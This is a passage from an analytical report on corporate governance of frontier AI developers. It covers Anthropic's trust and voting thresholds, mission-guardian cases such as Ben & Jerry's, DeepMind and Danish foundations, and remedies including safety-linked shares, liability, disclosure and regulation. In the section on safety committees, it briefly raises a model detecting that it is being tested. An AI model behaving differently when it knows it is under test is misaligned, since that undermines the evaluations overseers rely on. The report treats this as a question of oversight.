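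Other shareholders might need the founders' votes to reach 85 per cent, depending on which votes count. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares. Amazon, Google and the public benefit fund hold about 6 billion of them as Class N, which leaves at most 12 billion in Class A. The founders' 1.7 billion shares are about 14 per cent of that. The table uses these rough figures.

| Votes that count towards the 85 per cent | Founders' part | Could everyone else reach it? |
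| --- | --- | --- |
| The general vote, including the founders' Class F share | More than 50 per cent | No |
| Class A only, with today's holdings | About 14 per cent | Only if almost nobody else objected or failed to vote |
| Class A only, after the founders have given away 80 per cent of their stock | About 3 per cent | Yes, if no more than about 12 per cent of the shares held out |
| Class A only, after the business partners have sold all their Class N shares | About 9 per cent | Yes, if no more than about 6 per cent held out |

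凤凰网's wording best fits the reading that only Class A shares count. On that reading, the founders can almost protect the trust by themselves. If business partners own another 0.9 billion Class N shares, which is quite possible, the founders already have enough Class A shares to block the vote alone.

Amazon and Google cannot help to end the trust while they keep their non-voting Class N shares. An unaffiliated buyer of those shares could, because they would generally convert to voting Class A shares. The trust's protection would also weaken if the founders gave away shares, since the votes would pass to the recipients. In practice, the 85 per cent threshold for ending the trust would remain very hard to reach at a company with millions of small shareholders, many of whom would not vote.

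A patient investor would probably do better to press the trust to withdraw under the provision that allows it, which requires agreement only from the trustees and a board they mostly elect. OpenAI's nonprofit gave up the profit cap in much the same way, agreeing to remove it when large sums depended on the change.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's share. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained that share, the directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", in the words of the filing. That duty does not set a minimum standard for safety. Once both the trust's share and the founders' share were gone, ordinary shareholders would control the company.

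After the founders' control ends, Anthropic will have a staggered board, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Most large American companies have abandoned this arrangement because it makes boards slow to respond to shareholders.

### Who can take the trustees to court

The LTBT is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue. As its designers described it in 2023, the trust agreement can be enforced by Anthropic and by groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. A member of the public who feared a dangerous model could not bring a case. No attorney general oversees the trust, whereas two oversee OpenAI's foundation.

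Neither Anthropic's managers nor its shareholders have much reason to sue over lax safety. The managers would be asking a court to make the trustees stricter with them, and the shareholders would be paying for a lawsuit that would lower the value of their own stock. A group that owned 5 per cent of the company and forced it to give up the $50 billion release would lose $2.5 billion. In return, the group would avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its $75 billion stake, which is an expected loss of $75 million.

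The same shareholders might gladly sue trustees who were too cautious. The trustees must ensure that the company combines profit with its mission, so a plaintiff could argue that they had neglected profit. Trustees who had acted carefully and honestly would probably win, but they would know that too much caution was more likely to get them sued than too little.

### How observers judge the structure

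In its filing, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and defended the more intricate provisions as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility". There is a stronger case for the structure than the filing's wording suggests. Founders who have the votes can ignore a falling share price. If they become reckless, trustees with no money at stake can appoint directors to restrain them. If the trustees lose touch with the company, its employees can reject one of the trustees' choices. Somebody would have to win over more than one of these groups to get a reckless release past the board.

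Stokel-Walker is less sure that the arrangement would hold. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), he asks who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission, and recalls the defeat of OpenAI's board in 2023.

In November 2026, Tallarita discussed the filing with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare that presents the structure as an experiment in corporate governance. Tallarita's 2023 advice to constrain both investors and executives is a good test of that structure. Anthropic has constrained its investors about as tightly as a listed company can, but its executives much less. The chief executive and the president are among the founders who control three seats, and the president also sits on the committee that can object to one of the trust's choices.

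Another of those lessons was that independent directors need a positive reason to pursue the social goal. Anthropic's trustees have no shares to protect, but they also gain nothing when a danger does not materialise. Their reputations are the main thing at stake. A trustee would look foolish for blocking a model that rivals then released without harm, but would attract no attention for letting a harmless one through.

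Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite failure, in which mission guardians destroy a great deal of value and nobody can stop them. Fried complained to Fortune (2026) that the guardians of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's "couldn't easily be removed". Anthropic's shareholders can remove its trust, but the 85 per cent threshold is so high that the trust could survive even if most of them considered it disastrous. A much lower threshold, however, would let investors remove the trust for doing its job.

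Other critics think the founders hold the real power. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. Popular AI argues that the structure could protect research from impatient investors but gives a few people a great deal of authority. The founders don't have to give up their special share by any set date. They may choose to end their control from ten years after the listing, and otherwise it lasts until fewer than three of them remain.

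Founders who care about existential risk from AI may still use their votes better than any trust would, for as long as they believe in the mission.

### Where the pressure goes instead

Anthropic's listing is strong evidence against the claim that investors can always get around a company's governance. No shareholder can now use a vote, a takeover or, in all likelihood, a lawsuit to force the company to release a profitable but dangerous model.

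The founders have their own reasons to move quickly. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Founders who believe that will want to hurry even if they never sell a share. They also own about 9 per cent of the company between them, so a delay that cost the company $50 billion would cost them more than $4 billion, most of which they have promised to give away.

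Employees have fewer votes but more ways to hurt the company. They can decide who fills the designated seat, and they can leave. Suppliers have no general vote, but Anthropic depends on their chips and credit. For example, AMD has agreed to buy up to another $2.5 billion of stock as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips, so expanding more slowly would delay that money.

The trust is strongest when some of the founders, staff or suppliers agree with it. A warning from the trustees could sway a divided group of founders or give worried employees someone to support. The trust would be least useful against a release that all three groups wanted, because the trustees could win the board vote and still have nobody willing to carry out the decision.

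## What happened at other companies that tried to protect a mission

Anthropic's trust has not yet had a public dispute with the company's founders or investors. At the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, a board with a similar job fought the company's owner for more than four years and lost. Ben & Jerry's was not racing to develop a technology or paying for data centres, so its troubles can't be blamed on pressures specific to AI.

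### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and wanted it to benefit people as well as make a profit. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half of their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever agreed to fill only two of the board's 11 seats. The other nine directors chose one another and their successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

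Unilever kept control of money and operations and appointed the chief executive, who hired everyone else. The independent directors looked after the social mission, the company's charitable giving and the integrity of the brand. They could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.

This more or less worked for two decades. The directors say they stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. They sometimes thought about suing, but the two sides kept their quarrels private.

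The public fight was about selling Ben & Jerry's in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and those territories since the late 1980s. Activists began pressing the Ben & Jerry's board around 2014 to end sales in the territories, and Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took up their cause. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

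The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The independent directors told NBC that this was not their position. The promise would have been hard to keep anyway, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of their location, so leaving the territories probably meant leaving Israel as well.

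At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities under laws against boycotting Israel. New York's fund also sold its stake, worth $111 million. Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to let lapse, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the Hebrew and Arabic brand names and everything else he needed to sell the ice cream there indefinitely.

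The directors sued Unilever and settled that December. Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and later to pay $2 million a year for almonds from Palestinian farmers for at least ten years. The two sides then disagreed about which groups should get the money. An arbitrator found Unilever's objections reasonable, and the directors sued again in November 2024.

By then Unilever had decided to spin off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and it completed the split in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that applied to directors already in office, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

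Unilever prevailed because Ben & Jerry's independent directors could block decisions but had no means of carrying out their own. They had no staff or budget of their own, and they couldn't end sales in Israel without the cooperation of Unilever, which wanted the sales to continue.

### Whether mission guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter warn that mission guardians may cause "double trouble" by hurting investors and also bringing about the opposite of what they wanted, whereas most critics expect them to give in to investors. Guardians have little reason to stop when a plan is going badly, because nobody can dismiss them and nothing rewards them for advancing the mission. Fried and Reiter count Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI in 2023 as the only two companies whose guardians were fully protected from investors, and the arrangement broke down at both. Fried discloses having given expert evidence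 in a private arbitration related to one of these conflicts.

Unilever's investors were harmed, but it is unclear by how much. Fried and Reiter mention that the company's market value fell by almost $10 billion, or about 6 per cent, around the time of the announcement. However, Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and according to a news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall, the cause was rising commodity prices. They also note that Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but the Reuters headline they cite links this to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor.

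Whether the directors defeated their own purpose depends on what it was. If they wanted the ice cream off the shelves, they failed completely. But Zinger did not get the English trademarks, and the farmers were promised at least $20 million, so directors who mainly wanted to distance the brand from the territories may have thought the result was better than nothing. Fried and Reiter raise the possibility that taking a stand mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

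Two failures are also very little evidence, as the paper acknowledges. Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI's capped-profit structure lasted a little under five. That is two breakdowns in roughly 26 years of combined operation, or one every 13 years. If breakdowns happen at random at a constant rate, a 90 per cent confidence interval runs from one every four years, which should worry an investor, to one every 70, which an investor could accept.

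The two boards also had different aims. Fried and Reiter argue that the Israel decision fell outside Ben & Jerry's historic mission, which covered matters such as sustainable farming and charity, and that the charter required the mission to be nonpartisan. OpenAI's directors dismissed a chief executive they did not trust, which is an ordinary part of a board's job. A more narrowly written mission might have prevented the crisis at Ben & Jerry's but would not have helped at OpenAI.

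*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) interprets the ice-cream case the opposite way. It argues that the danger was an unchecked parent company with different motives, and proposes giving the parent duties towards the subsidiary's mission, similar to fiduciary duties. Both readings fit the facts, because the directors had enough power to start the fight but not enough to carry out their decision.

Holding back a dangerous AI model takes less cooperation than withdrawing a product from a country, because guardians only need people to refrain from releasing it. But Fried and Reiter point out that companies without guardians will rush to take up whatever profitable work is given up by companies that have them. With AI, that work could still be dangerous, whereas a rival selling ice cream in Ben & Jerry's place would not have put anyone in more danger.

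Fried and Reiter don't expect OpenAI to repeat its 2023 board crisis soon. Its directors are new, its competitors have caught up, and the old board's defeat showed how much a board needs the support of staff. They see more risk in the long run, because nobody in 2000 could have guessed what Ben & Jerry's directors would be fighting about in 2021.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

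When Google bought DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, in 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board and a ban on military uses. They then spent years negotiating with Google, which now owned the company, for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a form used by nonprofits because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google had ended the talks that spring.

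DeepMind had little to bargain with because Google owned it outright and funded it. The laboratory lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion debt the same year. An independent DeepMind would have needed another source of computing on that scale. Its researchers could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but they would have had to find someone to fund the same research on better terms.

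DeepMind's founders probably had their best chance to protect its mission in 2014, before they sold the company to Google, when Facebook was also interested in it. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology commercially urgent. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. This history is a good argument for setting up protections before taking the money, as Anthropic did when it created its trust before raising most of its funding.

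None of this required anyone to break a rule. DeepMind asked for an independent structure, but Google never gave up the right to decide. The case shows how an owner responded to such a request, but it provides little evidence about how well an independent structure would have protected the mission.

### Etsy and Danone under pressure from shareholders

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, relied on a certificate from the nonprofit B Lab, which certified in 2012 that the company met social and environmental standards. Etsy kept the certificate when it listed its shares in 2015. It remained an ordinary corporation, with no guardians of its mission and no special class of voting shares.

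By spring 2017 Etsy's shares were trading well below their listing price of $16. A hedge fund, black-and-white Capital, publicly demanded lower costs, and two larger investment firms bought stakes. The board replaced the chief executive in May, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff within about two months. In November Etsy announced that it would let its B Corp certification lapse. To keep the certification, B Lab's rules would have required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation, and that conversion took a two-thirds vote of the shareholders at the time.

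Investor pressure explains the speed of the job cuts better than the cuts themselves. Etsy was losing money and its growth had slowed, so a new chief executive might well have reduced costs without a hedge fund's letter. Letting the certificate lapse was closer to amoral drift, since keeping it would have cost little compared with the payroll. Etsy did not drop every commitment, though, and in 2019 it began paying to offset carbon emissions from its sellers' deliveries.

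Danone, the French food company, had stronger protection on paper. In June 2020 its shareholders voted by more than 99 per cent to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a company with social goals in its bylaws and a committee to monitor them. Nine months later, after the investment firms Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners had campaigned for new leadership, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change.

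Danone's shares had fallen by about a quarter in 2020, and Faber had already announced up to 2,000 job cuts. Investors would probably have turned on any chief executive with those results. After shareholders removed Faber, Danone kept its legal status and the social goals in its bylaws. It is harder to tell how much those goals then influenced decisions. A successor who had watched Faber's dismissal would have known that keeping the job depended mostly on financial results.

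Neither Etsy nor Danone had anything that prevented shareholders from replacing the people in charge. The founders' votes at Anthropic and the Foundation's votes at OpenAI now prevent this. Etsy and Danone are therefore better evidence of what happens without such protection than of what will happen at the leading AI developers.

### Foundations that have kept control for decades

In Denmark, foundations whose boards nobody can remove have controlled large companies for generations. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors of the drug company Novo Nordisk. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies and 70 per cent of its stock market by value.

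Usually a successful founder gives the company to a foundation late in life, and Danish law makes the gift irrevocable. The foundation's directors then choose their own successors. They earn fixed fees averaging about $13,000 a year and rarely if ever own shares in the company. Standard economic theory predicts that people with so little to gain or lose will let the managers become lazy or wasteful.

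Earlier studies, however, found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark were about as profitable as those with ordinary owners and had steadier earnings. Hansmann and Thomsen caution that foreign buyers often take over the most profitable ordinary companies, which then drop out of the comparison. They also note that foundations find it hard to raise new capital and may invest only in their best projects, which raises the average return but leaves good opportunities unused. Smaller foundation-owned companies, they add, tend to do worse than their peers.

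The record abroad is a little weaker. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* finds that foundation-owned companies finance themselves more conservatively than similar family businesses and perform somewhat worse.

Hansmann and Thomsen wanted to know why some foundations do better than others. They collected figures for 110 Danish companies and the foundations that controlled them between 2003 and 2008, and scored each foundation from 0 to 5. A foundation gained a point for each of these features:

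- No more than two of its directors also sit on the company's board.
- The company has outside shareholders, whether private or on the stock market.
- The foundation controls more than one company.
- It has its own address.
- Its charter includes a general charitable purpose.

Each extra point in a foundation's score was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher, where the average return was about 5 per cent. For the average company in the sample, with assets of a little over $500 million, that is roughly $5.5 million a year. Companies whose boards were mostly separate from the foundation's earned 6.4 per cent, against 3.8 per cent for the rest. Foundations with higher scores also replaced chief executives more often, especially when profits were poor.

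Good results might instead lead to good governance, since a profitable company can afford a separate office and more outside directors. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen scored the governance of 84 of the foundations as it was in 1998. Those scores predicted profits in 2003 to 2008, while 1998 profits did not predict later profits, which makes the reverse explanation less likely. But the link almost disappeared when they looked only at changes within each company, perhaps because the foundations' structures hardly changed in five years.

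Returns were highest when at least one director, but no more than a quarter of the foundation's board, also sat on the company's board, presumably because those directors kept the others informed. At OpenAI the overlap between the two boards is 82 per cent. None of Anthropic's trustees sits on the company's board. If the Danish pattern carries over, which is a big assumption, the people overseeing OpenAI are too close to the company to judge it, and Anthropic's trustees may not be involved enough to know what is going on.

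The founder may matter too. Hansmann and Thomsen noticed that foundation directors often describe their job as carrying out the founder's wishes, and suspect that this sense of duty replaces the missing financial incentive. By contrast, when a 1988 law let Danish savings banks become companies under foundations, those foundations had no admired founder to live up to, and a majority of each foundation's board had to sit on the bank's board. Only six of the 17 banks that converted survived to 2009.

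This is good evidence that self-appointed directors can run a business competently, but much weaker evidence that they will give up profit for the public, because the study measured profit. Fried and Reiter point out that Novo Nordisk's foundation needs the company's profits to pay for medical research and other good causes. Similarly, a trust with about 80 per cent of the votes at the American chocolate maker Hershey uses the income to support a school. Its trustees would breach their duty by appointing directors who put other goals ahead of profit.

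A foundation like that never has to choose between its mission and a very profitable product, but OpenAI's might. Closer parallels would be companies controlled by mission-minded bodies that want to influence how the business behaves, such as the clothing company Patagonia or Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. But Fried and Reiter note that these companies have no outside investors to press for profit over the mission.

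### Whether listed public benefit corporations behave differently

PBCs do have outside investors, and some have sold shares to the public since 2017. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) examined the charters of all 19 PBCs that had ever been listed by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies formed to make acquisitions. Dammann matched 17 of them with 20 ordinary corporations each, 340 in all, that were similar in size and had been listed for about as long.

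| Feature | Listed PBCs that had it, out of 19 |
| --- | --- |
| A supermajority vote needed to drop PBC status | 4 |
| Shares with unequal votes | 9 |
| Either of those two | 11 |
| B Lab certification, directly or through a subsidiary | 12 |
| At least one of the three | 16 |

Of the 15 companies that left their PBC status unprotected, 13 required a supermajority to change other parts of the charter. They evidently knew how to entrench a clause, so either they chose not to entrench this one or nobody thought of it. Dammann leans towards lawyers' inexperience as the explanation. Most of the law firms had advised only one PBC on going public, and firms with more practice wrote stronger protections.

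None of the 19 companies made it easier for shareholders to sue over a neglected mission. They shielded their directors from shareholder pressure about as often as ordinary companies did. Their boards' make-up and outside ratings of their social and environmental record were also practically indistinguishable from those of ordinary companies.

Dammann concludes that listed public benefit corporations are still experimenting and that lawmakers should wait before tightening the rules, since 16 of the 19 used at least one serious signal of commitment. That seems generous. Unequal voting rights protect the founder's aims, whatever they are. A certificate describes past behaviour, and a company can give it up, as Etsy did when keeping it became inconvenient.

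A company's charter is also weak evidence of how it behaves. The ratings are the study's closest measure of conduct, and they show no clear difference between PBCs and other companies, but with so few PBCs, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. No result in the study shows that becoming a PBC made a listed company give up profit it would otherwise have taken. Anthropic therefore has to rely mostly on the trust and the founders' votes to protect its mission.

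### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk fund their growth mainly from their own earnings, so their foundations seldom need anything from investors. The companies can also survive the loss of key staff, because departing employees can't take the patents or brands with them. In both cases, profit also funds the mission. The table applies the same tests to the companies with guardians and to DeepMind, which wanted guardians. The entries are rough judgements.

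| Company | Lives on steady profits | Can manage without new capital | Can replace its key staff | Profit and mission point the same way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Ben & Jerry's under Unilever | Probably | Yes, with a rich parent | Yes | Until 2021, mostly |
| DeepMind in 2021 | No | No | With difficulty | Not for its founders' main worry |
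| OpenAI in 2026 | No | No | With difficulty | Only where customers pay for safety |
| Anthropic after its listing | Not yet | For a year or more | With difficulty | Only where customers pay for safety |

Ben & Jerry's passes most of these tests but still failed to protect its mission, so the tests are not enough on their own. Its guardians lost once their idea of the mission conflicted with the owner's profits, and AI guardians exist to handle that same conflict.

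Anthropic is closest to meeting the condition on capital, at least until its larger commitments fall due. Anthropic and OpenAI both have an advantage over the Danish foundations, which must generally hold a large part of a company's shares to control it. Special shares let the guardians of the AI companies' missions keep their votes no matter how much stock the companies sell. OpenAI's investors got around this protection by attaching conditions to their money, which a company that needs less money can refuse.

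*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that AI start-ups rely on scarce talent more than most companies do, which makes staff the hardest part of protecting a mission. This could change as AI systems take over more of the research, making it easier for a board to dismiss a chief executive without losing the company. But researchers who worry about safety would also lose the leverage that may have helped bring about OpenAI's pause in 2026.

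## What could make safety commitments hold

A safety commitment is more likely to last if the people who could break it would lose money by doing so, or if someone outside the company can enforce it. Remedies inside the company mostly address pressure from employees and investors. Liability, audits and public rules can also constrain its rivals, which the company's board cannot do.

### Shares that depend on safety goals

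Ordinary shares give employees a reason to want fast growth, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests adding shares that reward caution. Many companies already grant performance share units, which typically convert after three years into more or fewer shares depending on results. An AI company could pay out more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents.

A large rise in the share price can outweigh this incentive. Suppose an engineer has $8 million of ordinary shares and $2 million of safety-linked ones, which she forfeits if the company skips a required test. Skipping it would let the company beat a rival to market and raise its share price by 50 per cent. If the company runs the test, the price stays the same and she keeps $10 million. If it skips the test, she loses the safety-linked shares, but her ordinary shares rise to $12 million, so she is $2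 million better off.

Let f be the fraction of her stock that depends on safety, and p the chance that a hasty launch costs her that part. She gains on average whenever the launch raises the share price by more than

fp ÷ (1 − fp)

| Part of her stock tied to safety | Price rise that outweighs a certain loss of it | Price rise that outweighs a one in ten chance of losing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% | 1% |
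| 20% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 100% | 5% |
| All of it | None is enough | 11% |

Rises of this size happen. Anthropic's valuation grew by more than 40 per cent between May and November 2026, excluding the new money it raised. No single launch caused that growth, but an employee who thinks a delay would end the company's lead might reason as if a single launch had caused it.

Safety-linked pay works better when there is less to gain from skipping safety tests. In the illustrative example, an early release earned $50 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion, a rise of 3.3 per cent. Tying about 3.2 per cent of each person's stock to completing the tests would cancel that gain. The condition has to be something observable, such as whether the company ran the tests. If the shares depended on avoiding a catastrophe, a one in 1,000 chance of losing them would deter almost nobody, and a catastrophe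 would probably make the ordinary shares worthless too.

Founders are the hardest to influence with safety-linked grants. Each Anthropic founder owns about $20 billion of stock, so offsetting a 50 per cent rise in its value would take a new grant of about $10 billion per founder.

The board or its pay committee usually decides whether the company met its goals. *Amoral Drift* cites research finding that executives nearly always hit the social and environmental targets in their pay plans, which suggests that boards set easy ones. The chapter favors an outside evaluator, such as Anthropic's trust. But an outside evaluator needs accurate data, and employees who lose shares when the company records an accident have a reason not to record it.

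If employees must wait three years to sell their shares, the company has time to discover leaked data or a biased product. But a researcher whose work contributes to a disaster ten years later will have sold her shares long before. The company could make her wait longer, but then she, or anyone who doubts the danger, might join a rival that pays without conditions.

### Debt that penalises a broken promise

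*Amoral Drift* also describes two unusual kinds of debt. A company that meets agreed social goals does not have to repay a corporate social responsibility bond. "Flexible low yield paper" is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either would raise cash to pay researchers and suppliers, so fewer of them would become superstakeholders with a claim on future profits.

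Bonds that the company repays only if it skips the tests would have to be very large. In the illustrative example, the company gains $48.5 billion by skipping the tests, after allowing for its own expected loss. If it also had to repay $10 billion of bonds, it would still come out $38.5 billion ahead. Nearly $50 billion of bonds would be enough to change the decision, but the buyers would lose all of that money if the company ran the tests, so only people willing to give it away would buy them.

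The cheap loan costs the lenders less. Suppose they lend $10 billion at 4 percentage points below the market rate, giving up $400 million a year in interest, and the loan converts into 2 per cent of the company if it drops its safety commitments. Those shares would be worth $30 billion, so the other shareholders would lose about $20 billion and have a good reason to oppose the change. The lenders would gain that $20 billion, so they would watch closely for a breach and might welcome one.

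Both instruments need a clear test of when a company has abandoned its mission. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it defended the change as a response to new circumstances, but a lender might have called it a breach. Lawyers could try to settle such questions in advance, but Gatti points out in Jotwell that corporate lawyers work for managers or investors, so it is unclear who would represent the public while they draft the terms.

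According to the chapter, the main obstacle is a shortage of willing buyers, because a private start-up cannot sell bonds to ordinary savers who might accept a lower return for a good cause. Anthropic has now listed its shares, so it could try selling to them. But Americans give only about $600 billion a year to all charities, and Anthropic's spending commitments alone exceed $900 billion. Such debt seems better suited to a small developer than to a leading one.

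### Safety committees and the choice of directors

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that states amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee on its board. The committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety, and is modeled on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. It would recommend safety rules to the full board, require regular audits and set up a way to hold managers to the rules. Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that this would cost young companies money they would rather spend on their models.

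Such a committee makes a board less dependent on its executives for information. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) illustrates the danger of this dependence with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron protected itself against losses through separate entities funded with its own shares, so the protection would fail when its share price fell. Strine, a former judge, thinks the directors would have seen this if they had asked managers to explain how the arrangement would work in a crisis. A director who understands AI could similarly ask what happens if a model detects that it is being tested.

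The committee could still fail in several ways. The rest of the board could reject the rules it recommends, whereas OpenAI's existing safety committee can halt a release. Its members might not be independent, because many qualified experts have worked for the leading developers or hope to. Fan and Nguyen suggest that candidates could appear on a list kept by the National Venture Capital Association, which represents the investors whose influence the committee is supposed to balance. A company could also avoid the requirement by incorporating in a state without it. Finally, Fan and Nguyen want boards to put safety first "for the benefit of the shareholders", which would leave out most of the harm from a catastrophe.

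Strine agrees that boards need a specialised committee, since audit committees are already overloaded and companies choose their members for financial skill. But Strine thinks American boards have sacrificed knowledge for independence. The chief executive is now typically the only insider on the board, and many of the other directors no longer run a business.

In Gatti's account, Tallarita recommends directors with different viewpoints and more "cognitive distance" than in ordinary companies, and a boardroom culture that rewards time spent on the job and vigorous argument. This would counter the tendency of people who build a technology to share blind spots. Variety can conflict with expertise, but a board of seven has room for both AI researchers, who may understand the test results but share the developers' assumptions, and outsiders, who may question those assumptions but misread the results.

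Appointing members with more expertise or more varied backgrounds doesn't give a board more power over people who can leave. OpenAI's board had some of both in 2023, but Sam Altman still returned as CEO days after the board fired him, when most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

### Making developers pay for accidents

Someone injured by an AI system usually has to prove that the company was careless or that its product was defective. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) expects courts to manage most cases under existing law, because they can generally trace the harm to a failure in design, testing or supervision. Petrin sees gaps where everyone took reasonable care but the system still did something nobody could have foreseen, and where the law requires intent but no human had any.

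Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. Strine would start with this rule and later allow a defence for companies with reliable evidence that their systems were safe. The burden of explaining an obscure technology would then fall on the company that sells it instead of the person it injured.

The liability rule can change what a company spends on safety. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $20 billion accident, and a $50 million test would halve that chance. If victims could prove carelessness in only three cases out of ten, the test would save the company an expected $30 million, so the company would skip it. Under strict liability, where victims don't have to prove carelessness, the test would save an expected $100 million and be worth running.

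Compulsory insurance makes the company pay for this risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer that covered the model above would have to charge at least $200 million, or $100 million if the company ran the test. The saving would appear in this year's accounts, where investors could see it. Every developer would have to buy a policy, so a careful company would pay less than a careless rival instead of bearing an extra cost alone. Insurers could also demand inspections.

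In the United States, the owner of each nuclear plant must buy insurance and also help pay for a serious accident at any other plant, up to a combined limit of about $16 billion. Owners therefore have a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. AI companies that shared liability in this way would have the same reason to check on their competitors.

Insurance cannot cover an existential catastrophe, and insurers have little data for pricing even smaller accidents. If they set premiums by a developer's reputation or the length of its safety documents, the developer would spend money on improving its reputation and writing longer documents.

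Strine would extend liability to the owners. If a subsidiary could not pay, its parent would have to, and if the company at the top could not pay either, its individual investors would. If investors shared the $500 trillion loss in the illustrative example in proportion to their holdings, someone with $1,000 of stock in the $1.5 trillion company would owe about $333,000. Courts could collect very little of this after a catastrophe, but the prospect of owing it would deter many savers from investing and make capital more expensive for risky developers. It would also deter investment in safe developers, since few savers can tell which are which.

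Strict liability designed specifically for AI was still theoretical in May 2026, according to Petrin. But the European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and do not require victims to prove carelessness. Victims must still show a defect, although courts can presume one when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

### Disclosure and whistleblowers

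Customers and regulators cannot respond to dangers they do not know about. Listed companies must tell investors about risks to the business, but these disclosures are uneven. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation of work by Gadinis, contrasts Microsoft's detailed voluntary reports on AI safety with the one sentence Meta gave to AI among the risks in its 2025 filing. Executives must personally certify the compulsory filings, but not the voluntary reports, which contain most of the substance.

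Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, covering harm to people other than investors. It would explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, but Chakravorti finds that its reports describe effort more than results.

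Speaking openly about AI risk can expose a company to legal costs. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A rule requiring every developer to publish the same facts would at least remove the advantage of staying silent.

Employees can reveal what official reports omit, and they often know about a problem before the board does. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff in their exit papers that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. After journalists revealed this, Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the condition. Strine recommends that boards invite such criticism and turn their pay committees into workforce committees that hear employees' concerns.

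Legal protection stops an employer from punishing a whistleblower, but it can't compensate her if her disclosure lowers the value of her shares. An engineer with $10 million of stock who expected her warning to cut the share price by a tenth would expect to lose $1 million. Protection therefore helps most with people who have already sold their shares or who care more about the danger than the money.

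### What the rules require at the end of 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines under them since August 2026. President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026.

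| | California | European Union | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties generally above 10²⁵ calculations | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents; respect whistleblower protections | Test models; assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee |
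| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more | None |

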